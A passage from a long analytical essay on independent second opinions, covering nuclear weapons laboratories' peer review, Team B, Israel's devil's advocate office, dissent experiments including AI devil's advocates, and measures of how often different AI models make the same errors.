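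The laboratories did dual revalidation only once, then replaced it with smaller, less formal reviews that they found less cumbersome. It had taken two teams years to cover one of the several types of warhead in the stockpile. Even an organization with two full design laboratories found it hard to have everything done twice.

Part of the replacement is a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or judgement. The law has required one in the annual assessment of the stockpile since 2003. The team has members from all three laboratories and reports to the laboratory director. It challenges the assumptions of the people who designed or maintain the weapon, but it does not have to produce a complete assessment of its own.

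The *Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process* comes closer to a second opinion. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and their overseer, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), started it in 2008, and Congress later authorized and funded it. It works as follows:

1. A director chooses questions about the safety, reliability or effectiveness of each warhead for which that director's laboratory is responsible, and sends them to the other laboratory.
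2. A team there studies the weapon with its own methods. It builds its own computer model, which has to reproduce the results of past tests, and simulates whether the weapon would meet its requirements.
3. The team reports straight to the director who asked.
4. The director gets a response from the laboratory's own designers, and uses both documents in writing the annual letter that assesses the stockpile.

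No money depends on the outcome, and current and former directors told the Academies that the process works because neither laboratory wins or loses. Each laboratory also gains a working model of the other's warheads, so it can help quickly if a fault appears. The process is limited as a safeguard because the director chooses the questions, which may not cover a flaw that nobody at the first laboratory suspects. The director can also give the reviewers' report little weight, so the process suits a leader who already wants to hear objections.

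### What the National Academies found

The Academies' committee judged these reviews "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year. About half involved only one laboratory. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included someone from outside the nuclear weapons complex.

Few of the reviews led to a major change of course. The National Academies offered two explanations: the designers were usually right, and preparing for a review often led them to find their own mistakes first. If the second explanation is correct, counting the errors that reviewers catch understates what the reviews achieve. The designers may have taken more care, rather than shirking as Sagan described, because they had to explain their calculations to experts who could embarrass them.

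Several of the most useful contributions came from people who lacked the usual weapons experience. Sandia's own reviewers repeatedly missed a mathematical error in a safety feature of a warhead's firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. Los Alamos and Livermore also disagreed about how plutonium changes as it ages, until someone who had worked on nuclear fuel but not on weapons suggested a method that both adopted. The committee warned that a panel of insiders alone may be too close to a technology to see its weak points.

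Finding a problem did not always lead to a repair. In one case the reviewers' evidence was too weak to persuade a production team to spend money. In other cases the Air Force or Navy declined to act, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

The committee also looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear example. This is weak reassurance, since a flaw that both laboratories overlooked could stay hidden for decades. All fourteen committee members agreed with the report, but Peercy, who co-chaired the committee, told Congress that some of the outside experts who reviewed the draft had not fully supported its conclusions. The other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, said the committee had accommodated their comments. When Representative Jim Cooper asked to see the comments, he learned that the Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential.

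#### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s the two laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be safer and easier to manufacture, and to need no explosive test. Both produced innovative designs. Each team then criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by their own managers and by officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but the scientists had to hear it in front of their customers before they could answer it among themselves. Congress cancelled the programme in 2008, and seven years later the committee still found resentment at both laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA. Dimitri Kusnezov, the NNSA's chief scientist, remembered the contest more warmly, saying it had brought people together and pushed them hard.

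The committee recommended that the NNSA put its requirements and selection criteria in writing before any future contest, and let the rivals criticize each other in private before they present their results. Ministers who want competitive analysis could follow the same order. But two teams of analysts meeting in private may settle on a compromise, and ministers would then never learn that they had disagreed. Warhead designers are less able to compromise because each design has to work on its own.

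#### Shared codes and shared staff

Some observers had told the committee that Los Alamos and Livermore were becoming too alike. Staff and managers moved between them, and the Energy Department encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods of analysis. The committee recommended that the two keep independent design capabilities with different approaches, and asked the directors to watch who sat on review panels. After the hearing, Cooper asked in writing whether reviews would suffer if the two laboratories had identical boards. Peercy and Dahlburg replied that the risk could be avoided if each director stayed vigilant.

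That protection is weak. Sharing a code saves money immediately, but the loss of independence goes unnoticed until both laboratories make the same mistake. A director under pressure to cut costs therefore has a strong incentive to agree to one more shared tool.

### Whether both laboratories now use the same AI

In the summer of 2025 the two laboratories appeared to be choosing different AI suppliers, although the division did not appear to be strict. Livermore gave its whole staff access to Anthropic's Claude for research that included nuclear deterrence, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025). In August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Venado serves all three weapons laboratories, and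 Los Alamos added that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of purposes. In *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*, Anthropic presented Livermore's use of Claude as an example that other laboratories could learn from and adapt.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then put Livermore's choice in doubt. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and that the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of the technology in March 2026. But in October, Wilkinson (2026) listed Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Google among the contributors to an Energy Department research consortium, in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute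 credits for Genesis Mission*. Whether Livermore's weapons scientists still use Claude is unclear.

Meanwhile, the three national security laboratories have been building an AI model together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype named Chandler. Because the laboratories hold secret data that they cannot easily exchange, they use *federated learning*. Each trains a copy of the same model on its own data. Software then averages the copies' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and sends the result back for another round. Each laboratory's data stay on site, but all three end up with the same model.

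Chandler is still far from everyday use. Carlson (2026) reported in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the team had begun with Meta's Llama models and added one from Nvidia, but had not finished federated training of the largest version, and that barriers to widespread adoption remained. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the aim is to build models for nuclear deterrence work at all three laboratories, to shorten modernization programmes that now take more than a decade.

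The two laboratories have access to some of the same AI and are building more of it together, but there is no sign that their verdicts on warheads, which still come from separate simulation codes, depend on a single model. Shared models could still affect those verdicts indirectly. If designers at both laboratories asked one model which assumptions to examine, or had it write parts of their codes, the same mistake could enter both laboratories' work while that work still looked independent. Carlson's team is also adapting its method to train models of partial differential equations, which describe how heat, pressure and materials change over time. A shared model of this kind would be much closer to the calculations in which the laboratories' differences are most valuable.

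A shared model could make each laboratory more accurate and still increase the number of mistakes that neither could catch. Suppose that the laboratories, like the cabinet's two advisers, are each wrong on 10% of questions with a correlation of 0.2, so that both are wrong on 2.8%. If a shared model cut each laboratory's error rate to 6% but raised the correlation to 0.6, both would be wrong on 3.7%, about a third more often than before. Each director would have good reason to be pleased, because their own laboratory would make fewer mistakes. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for the laboratories.

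### The critics' case

Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization in New Mexico, thinks the country pays far too much for a second laboratory's opinion. In *The Future of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories*, Mello (2014) argued that the two laboratories were substantially redundant. He thought peer review was good, but that duplicated resources led to "entrepreneurial mission inflation", in which laboratories with more capacity than they need look for new work.

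Livermore's history gives this some support. Its scientists developed a nuclear ramjet engine that passed its tests in 1964. A week later, the Defense Department cancelled the project because it had no need for such an engine. Livermore scientists also studied using nuclear explosions to dig a canal across Central America. Government agencies backed both projects, so the laboratory was not solely to blame, but a smaller one might have been less inclined to take them on.

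Mello proposed cutting the combined budget of the two laboratories by roughly half over four years. In one version, Livermore would lose about $550 million of its weapons funding, or 55%, and become mainly a peer-review laboratory. Even this severe critic's plan would therefore leave the second laboratory about $450 million a year for weapons work. Mello advised against closing Livermore completely, though he preferred closure to keeping both budgets as they were, so his objection is mostly to the second laboratory's size. The committee replied briefly that keeping two independent capabilities was expensive but that the benefits were likely to outweigh the expense. It offered no calculation to support this.

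Mello also accused the laboratories of using their annual letters on the stockpile to resist budget cuts, "essentially blackmailing the government for appropriations". He gave no example. But the laboratories do have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether the weapons are sound and also receive the money to look after them. A second laboratory doesn't remove the conflict if both benefit from the same warnings about the stockpile.

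Rivals can also be wrong about each other. Washington Monthly recounts that Livermore scientists reviewed Los Alamos's design for the W88 warhead at the end of the Cold War and advised against building it because they thought it unsafe. According to the magazine, they were wrong, and Los Alamos took their verdict as an insult. But the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied both laboratories, told the magazine that rivalry helps outsiders learn about problems. When he wanted to know what was wrong with Livermore's giant laser, he would ask people at Los Alamos. A merger would save money and make it easier to cut surplus staff, but outsiders would lose that source of information.

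The most serious objection is that competition between weapons designers creates pressure to build what they design. The committee recommended that the laboratories hold a contest perhaps every five years and build prototypes, and it acknowledged that critics would see this as a step towards a new arms race. It answered that the prototypes would never enter the stockpile or be exploded, and that a few dozen staff could do most of the work. It argued that without such practice the country would lose the people who could design a warhead.

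Cooper was not convinced and asked how a contest could be real without being real. He also pointed out that the committee had taken no advice from the State Department on how other countries would react. Dahlburg replied that the committee could make recommendations only to the NNSA. The exchange shows a limit of technical rivalry. Two laboratories can check whether a warhead would work, but both have a stake in whether the country needs a new one, so somebody else has to answer that question.

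### What a cabinet's advisers lack

The laboratories' use of separate tools is the cheapest part of their arrangement for a cabinet to copy. Its second team would need to start from the original reports and work without the first team's AI model. The three ministries that misread the armoured brigades lacked this separation, even though they had different buildings, budgets and ministers.

Expertise is harder to duplicate. A Livermore team can redo a Los Alamos assessment from the beginning because its members know how to design a warhead. Few foreign ministries employ anyone who could do the same for a defence ministry's analysis of troop movements. A small agency can borrow some expertise, as INR did when it relied on Energy Department experts, including some from the weapons laboratories, in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes. Another option is an internal review team, which Sandia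 uses because it has no full American counterpart. The team's members serve for up to three years and report straight to the laboratory's director. This is cheaper than a rival laboratory, but Sandia can also test most of what it makes, which a cabinet cannot do in advance with a forecast of war.

Livermore's funding also did not depend on its being right straight away. A second team of analysts in a ministry is more vulnerable to cuts, because it looks wasteful if it usually agrees with the first team and worse if it disagrees and turns out to be wrong. The laboratories have also had time, because a warhead changes little over decades. The W76 teams could spend years on their reports, while a cabinet with brigades on its border may have days. Unless the second team already exists and knows the subject when a crisis begins, it will probably have to accept most of the first team's work.

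Above all, the advisers lack a record of tests. Any new model of a warhead has to reproduce the results of explosions from before 1992, so a laboratory with a dissenting view can show that its methods fit the evidence. A cabinet's analysts can study past crises, but no two are alike, and the analysts already know how each one ended. The laboratories' advantage is also shrinking. The committee warned in 2015 that within about a decade there would be no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon.

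## Appointing people to challenge the main analysis

The United States set up Livermore as a second weapons laboratory, but few governments would pay for a whole second institution to check their forecasts of war. It is cheaper to bring in outsiders once to redo a particular analysis, as the United States did in 1976, or to keep a small office whose staff argue against the prevailing view, as Israeli military intelligence has done since the 1970s. The American outsiders gave a clear warning that was mostly wrong, yet official estimates moved towards it. The Israeli office also gave a clear warning, which senior officers did not act on although it was broadly right.

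### Team B and the Soviet missile estimates

In the mid-1970s, US intelligence agencies regularly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviewed intelligence for the White House, thought these estimates had understated the Soviet build-up. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorize a "competitive analysis", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted, replying that it was hard to see how "an ad hoc independent group of analysts" could do better than the agencies, as quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Team B*. The board asked again in April 1976, after George H. W. Bush had replaced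 Colby, and Bush agreed.

The organizers set up three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives, and gave them the data that the agencies' analysts used. The other side, "Team A", was the group already working on that year's estimate. The two sides wrote their drafts separately, then met formally three times to argue over them.

Members of the advisory board, who had complained that the estimates were too mild, helped choose the panels that would judge those estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, Pipes later said he chose Paul Wolfowitz as his main adviser because Richard Perle, a well-known hawk, "recommended him so highly".

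Pipes's panel concluded that the agencies had read American ideas into Soviet behaviour. American strategy was based on the view that neither side could win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. The panel argued that Soviet leaders rejected this view and were building forces to fight, survive and win such a war. It also faulted the agencies for studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. *From the Archives* (2025), a National Institute for Public Policy publication that reprints parts of the panel's report, says American analysts still do this.

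The Senate committee approved of asking outsiders to criticize the estimates. It found the technical panels the most rewarding, because both sides made concessions and learned something. But it judged that the choice of members for the panel on objectives had "predetermined" the result. That panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents. Someone also leaked a garbled version to the press.

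Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection reasonable, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have called for people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee was in effect accusing scholars of writing to order.

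Nobody has to write to order for selection to fix the answer. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30% chance that the agencies are understating a threat. A panel of mixed opinions would say so in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, so if the panel raises the alarm, the president should now put the chance at 63%. A panel of people already known to be alarmed might say so in 95% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones. Its alarm should move the president only from 30% to 31%, even if every member is sincere. (The percentages are invented.)

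Moynihan's defence is still partly convincing, because a one-sided panel can find evidence that everyone else missed. But the president then has to have that evidence checked point by point, and should give almost no weight to the panel's overall verdict. The technical panels may have done better because their claims were easier to check than a claim about what Soviet leaders wanted.

### What Soviet documents later showed

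The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop complained that nobody can assess an estimate without asking whether it was true. Thirty years later, Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to check whether the estimates were true.

Much of the dispute concerned how accurate Soviet missiles were. Only an accurate warhead can destroy a missile in a concrete silo. If Soviet warheads could destroy most American land-based missiles before launch, Soviet leaders might be tempted to strike first or threaten to. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land.

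| Soviet missiles | US estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First type with separately aimed warheads, estimated before Team B | about 470 m | 650–700 m |
| The same missiles, estimated after Team B | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, flight-tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

The agencies had overstated the missiles' accuracy before the outsiders arrived, and they overstated it further after the exercise. Podvig considers the change from 470 to 400 metres minor in itself, but it mattered more once American analysts also mistook the improved versions for a more advanced generation that they had not expected until the 1980s. By 1981, official estimates held that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75% to 80% of America's Minuteman missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

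The evidence on Soviet intentions is less direct, but it also counts against Pipes's panel. After a long internal argument, Soviet leaders chose around 1970 to put their new missiles in hardened silos, where the missiles could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War denied having sought the ability to strike first or fight a nuclear war. *Team B* cites the historian Raymond Garthoff, who concluded that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong.

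The board had some basis for its original complaint. Wallop recalled that analysts had first predicted that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that they would not greatly exceed the American number, and had been wrong both times. But the board wrongly assumed that analysts who had underestimated the number of missiles must also be underestimating their accuracy. A panel chosen for the opposite prejudice would probably have come closer to the truth about accuracy, but nobody in 1976 had a reason to appoint one.

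### Israel's devil's advocate office

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose intelligence officers had clung to a theory, later known as "the conception", that Egypt was not ready to go to war. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, recommended a safeguard, and the army set up a devil's advocate unit in response, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The unit, called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely"), questions the army's assessments. Its head can write to senior commanders and politicians and speak at the meetings where military intelligence settles its views.

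The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12, describes how the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the prevailing view of Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, in September 2023. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet. The officer argued that it would soon start a confrontation because it felt threatened by Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. He sent notes making this case on 21 and 26 September. He also made it in person at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at one of the military intelligence chief's weekly discussions on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked on 7 October.

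Unlike the analyst's annexed note about field hospitals, the officer's warnings went to the top, but they did not change the assessment. According to the Cipher Brief, senior officials held to it as an article of faith and read contrary signs as exceptions. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that an army investigation found at least five warning signs from the evening and night before the attack, one of them involving dozens of mobile-phone SIM cards, and that officers explained them away.

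Ignorance of the danger cannot explain the failure. The fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war fell that October, and Israeli newspapers and broadcasters discussed at length the conception and whether such a failure could happen again. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, sent the unit a letter warning that it could happen again (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

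There are two reasons to be cautious about crediting the officer with foresight. The story comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, when everyone knew the outcome, although the notes should be on file. He had also predicted a confrontation rather than an invasion, and a confrontation could have meant rocket fire of the kind Israel had seen many times.

The officer's duty to object may also have weakened the warning. In the earlier example of an adviser who gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, an office that objected to every answer would catch all 100 errors and raise 900 false alarms. Its readers would have to review ten answers for each error found, compared with two if they had an independent and equally accurate second adviser. A real office objects less often than that, but a commander who receives its note still has to ask whether the officer is worried or just doing the job. To judge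 how much attention the four warnings deserved, one would need to know how many similar ones the office had sent in quieter years.

### Assigned and authentic dissent in experiments

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran experiments to test whether people respond differently when a dissenter is sincere. Nemeth describes them in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and Nemeth knew from earlier trials that nearly everyone would favour a low sum. Each participant saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance.

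In some groups all three agreed with the participant. In others one of them argued for a high sum, using the same words whether the participant believed this was the person's real opinion or something the experimenter had asked for. Afterwards participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

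Appointing a challenger who believes the argument worked less well than authentic dissent in the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). Groups discussed a management problem with an accomplice who typed from a fixed script. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates. Knowing that the devil's advocate was sincere made no difference, so being asked to object was enough to lose the benefit of authentic dissent.

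The Israeli officer was in a similar position. He seems to have believed what he wrote, but it was also his job to write it. Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot persuade someone who is playing a part, so they stop trying and stop thinking.

The published abstract and Nemeth's article report which groups did better but not by how much. The outcomes they report are thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues came closer to measuring correct decisions by using a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member holds some facts that the others lack and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option at the start hardly ever solved it. Groups that began in real disagreement did significantly better, even when every member started with a wrong preference, mainly because they discussed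 the problem more intensely. They did better still if one member favoured the right answer from the start.

However, *Improving deliberation*, a set of teaching notes by Collins, describes the research on devil's advocates as mixed, with some studies finding that they help. The evidence suggests that an assigned critic is probably better than silence in some settings but a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees, as INR's analysts did in 2002. An advisory monoculture makes real dissenters scarce, so a cabinet may have none to invite.

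### AI models as devil's advocates

An AI model is cheap to use as a devil's advocate, can keep raising objections and has no career to risk, though it might seem poorly suited to the role because few people credit it with convictions. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried one on groups who were predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the program's training data. RiskComp was right in 66% of cases overall but in only 48% of cases involving those defendants.

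When the AI critic argued against the majority view within the group, it made no significant difference to how well people used RiskComp. When it argued against RiskComp's prediction and answered members' arguments, groups became better at following the program when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. This suggests that governments should have the critic challenge the AI's answer instead of the officials. But groups improved mainly on the kinds of defendant RiskComp was trained on. The critic helped much less on unfamiliar cases, where the program was no better than chance and people most needed to doubt it.

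Rank matters too. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with twelve groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were to decide the junior's bonus. An AI model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, but they did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing.

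A follow-up with 24 groups, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a private channel. The junior could send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The idea was to protect the junior, but it backfired. Juniors' sense of safety fell to 3.17, from 4.25 without any AI, because they watched the seniors brush their arguments aside. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Across the whole study, about 80% of decisions went the seniors' way. The relay had turned authentic dissent into something that looked assigned, and the seniors treated it accordingly. (The follow-up is weak confirmation of the earlier result on counterarguments. The juniors' safety scores match to two decimal places, so it probably includes the same groups.)

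The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three strangers worked on a hidden-profile task about hiring. One AI model read the chat and scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. If the highest score passed 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the message. Neither model was given the correct answer. With this help, 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it.

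It is unclear how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because the groups received all three kinds of help together. A group also counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups that received help were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra agreement, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement. The researchers had also given each member information pointing to a different candidate, so the groups started out with disagreement, which a cabinet in an advisory monoculture lacks.

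None of these experiments tested a critic that ran on the same model as the adviser. A fourth copy of the assistants that misread the armoured brigades would have produced objections if told to attack their conclusion. Some of those objections might have been good, but the copy could easily have overlooked the field hospitals too.

### How the US Army lost its red teams

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Army invested in red teams that tried to see its plans as an enemy would. It trained them at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, but has since closed the school. In September 2025 it also removed the red-team posts from its divisions (Hendell 2026, *Farewell to the US Army's Red Team*, The Forge).

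Hendell gives several reasons why support for red teams faded. The Army had wanted them while it was fighting insurgents in societies it did not understand, and it lost interest when it returned to preparing for large conventional battles. Thinking like an enemy is also hard, and the Army was more used to defending posts and budgets in Congress. Hendell's main reason is that a division at home spends its time recruiting and training to fixed standards, so the correct result is already defined and a red team has little to challenge.

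A unit that questions assumptions can lose its posts without a scandal or proven failure, because it does its most valuable work in rare crises and has to justify its funding in the quiet years between them. Closing a school also makes later cuts easier, since fewer incoming officers know what the posts are for. The people the unit advises may not miss it either. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the groups that argued with the AI critic of RiskComp made the best decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. A ministry that judged its red team by asking colleagues whether it had helped could abolish one that worked.

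Hendell hopes the habit will survive informally and as part of the Army's new enthusiasm for innovation. That seems optimistic, because innovation staff mostly look for new equipment, and generals who want drones quickly may not welcome someone asking whether they need them.

### Choosing members, access, term and task

Whoever sets up a challenge has to decide who will choose the panel and then who will sit on it. The Senate committee wanted panels that were "broadly representative". This guards against another Team B, but members of a broad panel can also compromise on a bland text. Another option is to appoint two small panels with opposite leanings and have each answer the other in writing. In 1976 a panel that doubted the accuracy of Soviet missiles would at least have forced Pipes's side to defend its numbers. In either case, an official who has already complained about the analysis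 should not pick the critics. If somebody in the government already disagrees, that person should join under their own name, since the experiments give little reason to assign someone to play a dissenter when a real one is available.

Deciding what critics should have access to is easier. They need the underlying data, and the B panels worked from the agencies' own. Critics who see only the finished paper can do little more than check its logic. Critics also need opponents of equal standing, because a senior critic can win a debate against a junior analyst by arguing better, without being right.

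Outsiders appointed for a single task have no post to protect, but they disband before anyone can check their forecasts, so they face no consequences for being wrong. Permanent staff build up a record that readers can consult, but readers also learn to discount them. A fixed term of two or three years, like that of Sandia's internal reviewers, is a sensible compromise if the office keeps the forecasts of past members. The office's funding should come from outside the departments it criticizes, and the Army's experience suggests protecting that funding for longer than one quiet period.

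The remaining choice is whether critics must offer their own estimate. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two approaches in 25 groups working on a planning problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who only criticizes, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a counter-proposal against the original. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. This modestly supports using criticism alone, which a small office can also produce in an afternoon.

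A rival estimate has an advantage over criticism because it can be proved wrong. Podvig could check the figure of 400 metres against Soviet records, but no archive can show whether an estimate was complacent. The Israeli officer did offer a rival forecast, but its terms, "soon" and "a confrontation", gave his readers nothing definite to look for. If his notes had listed what Hamas would have to do in the days before an attack, the officers who received five warning signs on the last night could have compared the signs with that list.

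## Measuring how often different AI models make the same mistakes

The earlier calculations of what a second adviser adds used a correlation of 0.77 between AI models' errors. That figure came from forecasts by models that their makers have since replaced. Other published figures run from about 0.2 to more than 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted, so a government needs to know what a figure measures before using it in a formula.

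### Why agreement is a poor measure

Counting how often two models give the same answers to the same questions mostly measures how accurate the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent, because both are right that often. For two models that are each right half the time, the minimum is 25%.

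A fairer measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and give the same answer on 900. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer on about 820 (both right on 810 and both wrong on 10). They agree on 80 more questions than expected, out of a possible 180, so their score is 80/180, or 0.44. Researchers call this score *error consistency*, and it equals the correlation ρ when the two models are equally accurate.

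Many questions have more than two possible answers. If an invasion is coming, but one ministry's model classifies the brigades' movements as an exercise and another's classifies them as a bluff, both are wrong, but ministers can at least see that the models disagree. Error consistency counts this case as a match. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which compares the probabilities that two models give to every option. If one model gives an option 51% and the other gives it 49%, CAPA treats them as nearly alike, even if their top answers differ.

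A simpler measure takes only the questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. This comes close to capturing a cabinet's fear that its advisers will make the same mistake, but it leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet both be wrong on only one question in a thousand, so a government needs both numbers.

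### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to use the simpler measure. It uses published results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

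More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, while having the same maker was associated with a rise of about 2. On Hugging Face, having the same maker was associated with a rise of about 7 points, and the same increase in accuracy with a rise of about 1. Some similarities were hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced a connection between them.

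However, the chance figure of one third is too low, because test writers include wrong options that look right, and these attract people as well as models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked right. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

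### Errors in forecasts

Questions about the future are closer to what a cabinet asks. In the first of his three studies, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Outcomes counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs, which gives the mean of 0.77. All three models overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

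Some of this correlation would remain even if the models made no mistakes. Two forecasters who both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin will have identical errors, always plus or minus 0.5, so their errors will have a correlation of 1. Spiro's figure therefore combines shared misjudgements with surprises nobody could have foreseen, and is probably too high for the yes-or-no calculations. It is also hard to compare with the lower range for human forecasters, which came from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions.

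Newer forecasting studies compare the forecasts themselves instead of the errors. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted the results of 104 football matches, and the mean correlation between their probabilities was 0.943. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since any two informed fans would also agree on most favourites. The improvement from averaging the forecasts is a better guide to how much the models differ. The squared error of the average forecast is lower than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts by exactly their mean squared distance from that average. If two models say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the gain of 0.01 is the square of each model's distance from 70%. In the football study, averaging all seven models' forecasts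 improved a typical error score of over 0.5 by only 0.0047, so the models hardly disagreed.

Some models are less alike than others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, put 113 questions from mid-2025 to models whose training data ended before then. The forecasts of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4's were further away but about as accurate. Because there were so few questions, the researchers are more confident in the order of the models than in the sizes of the gaps between them.

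### The best figure for recent models

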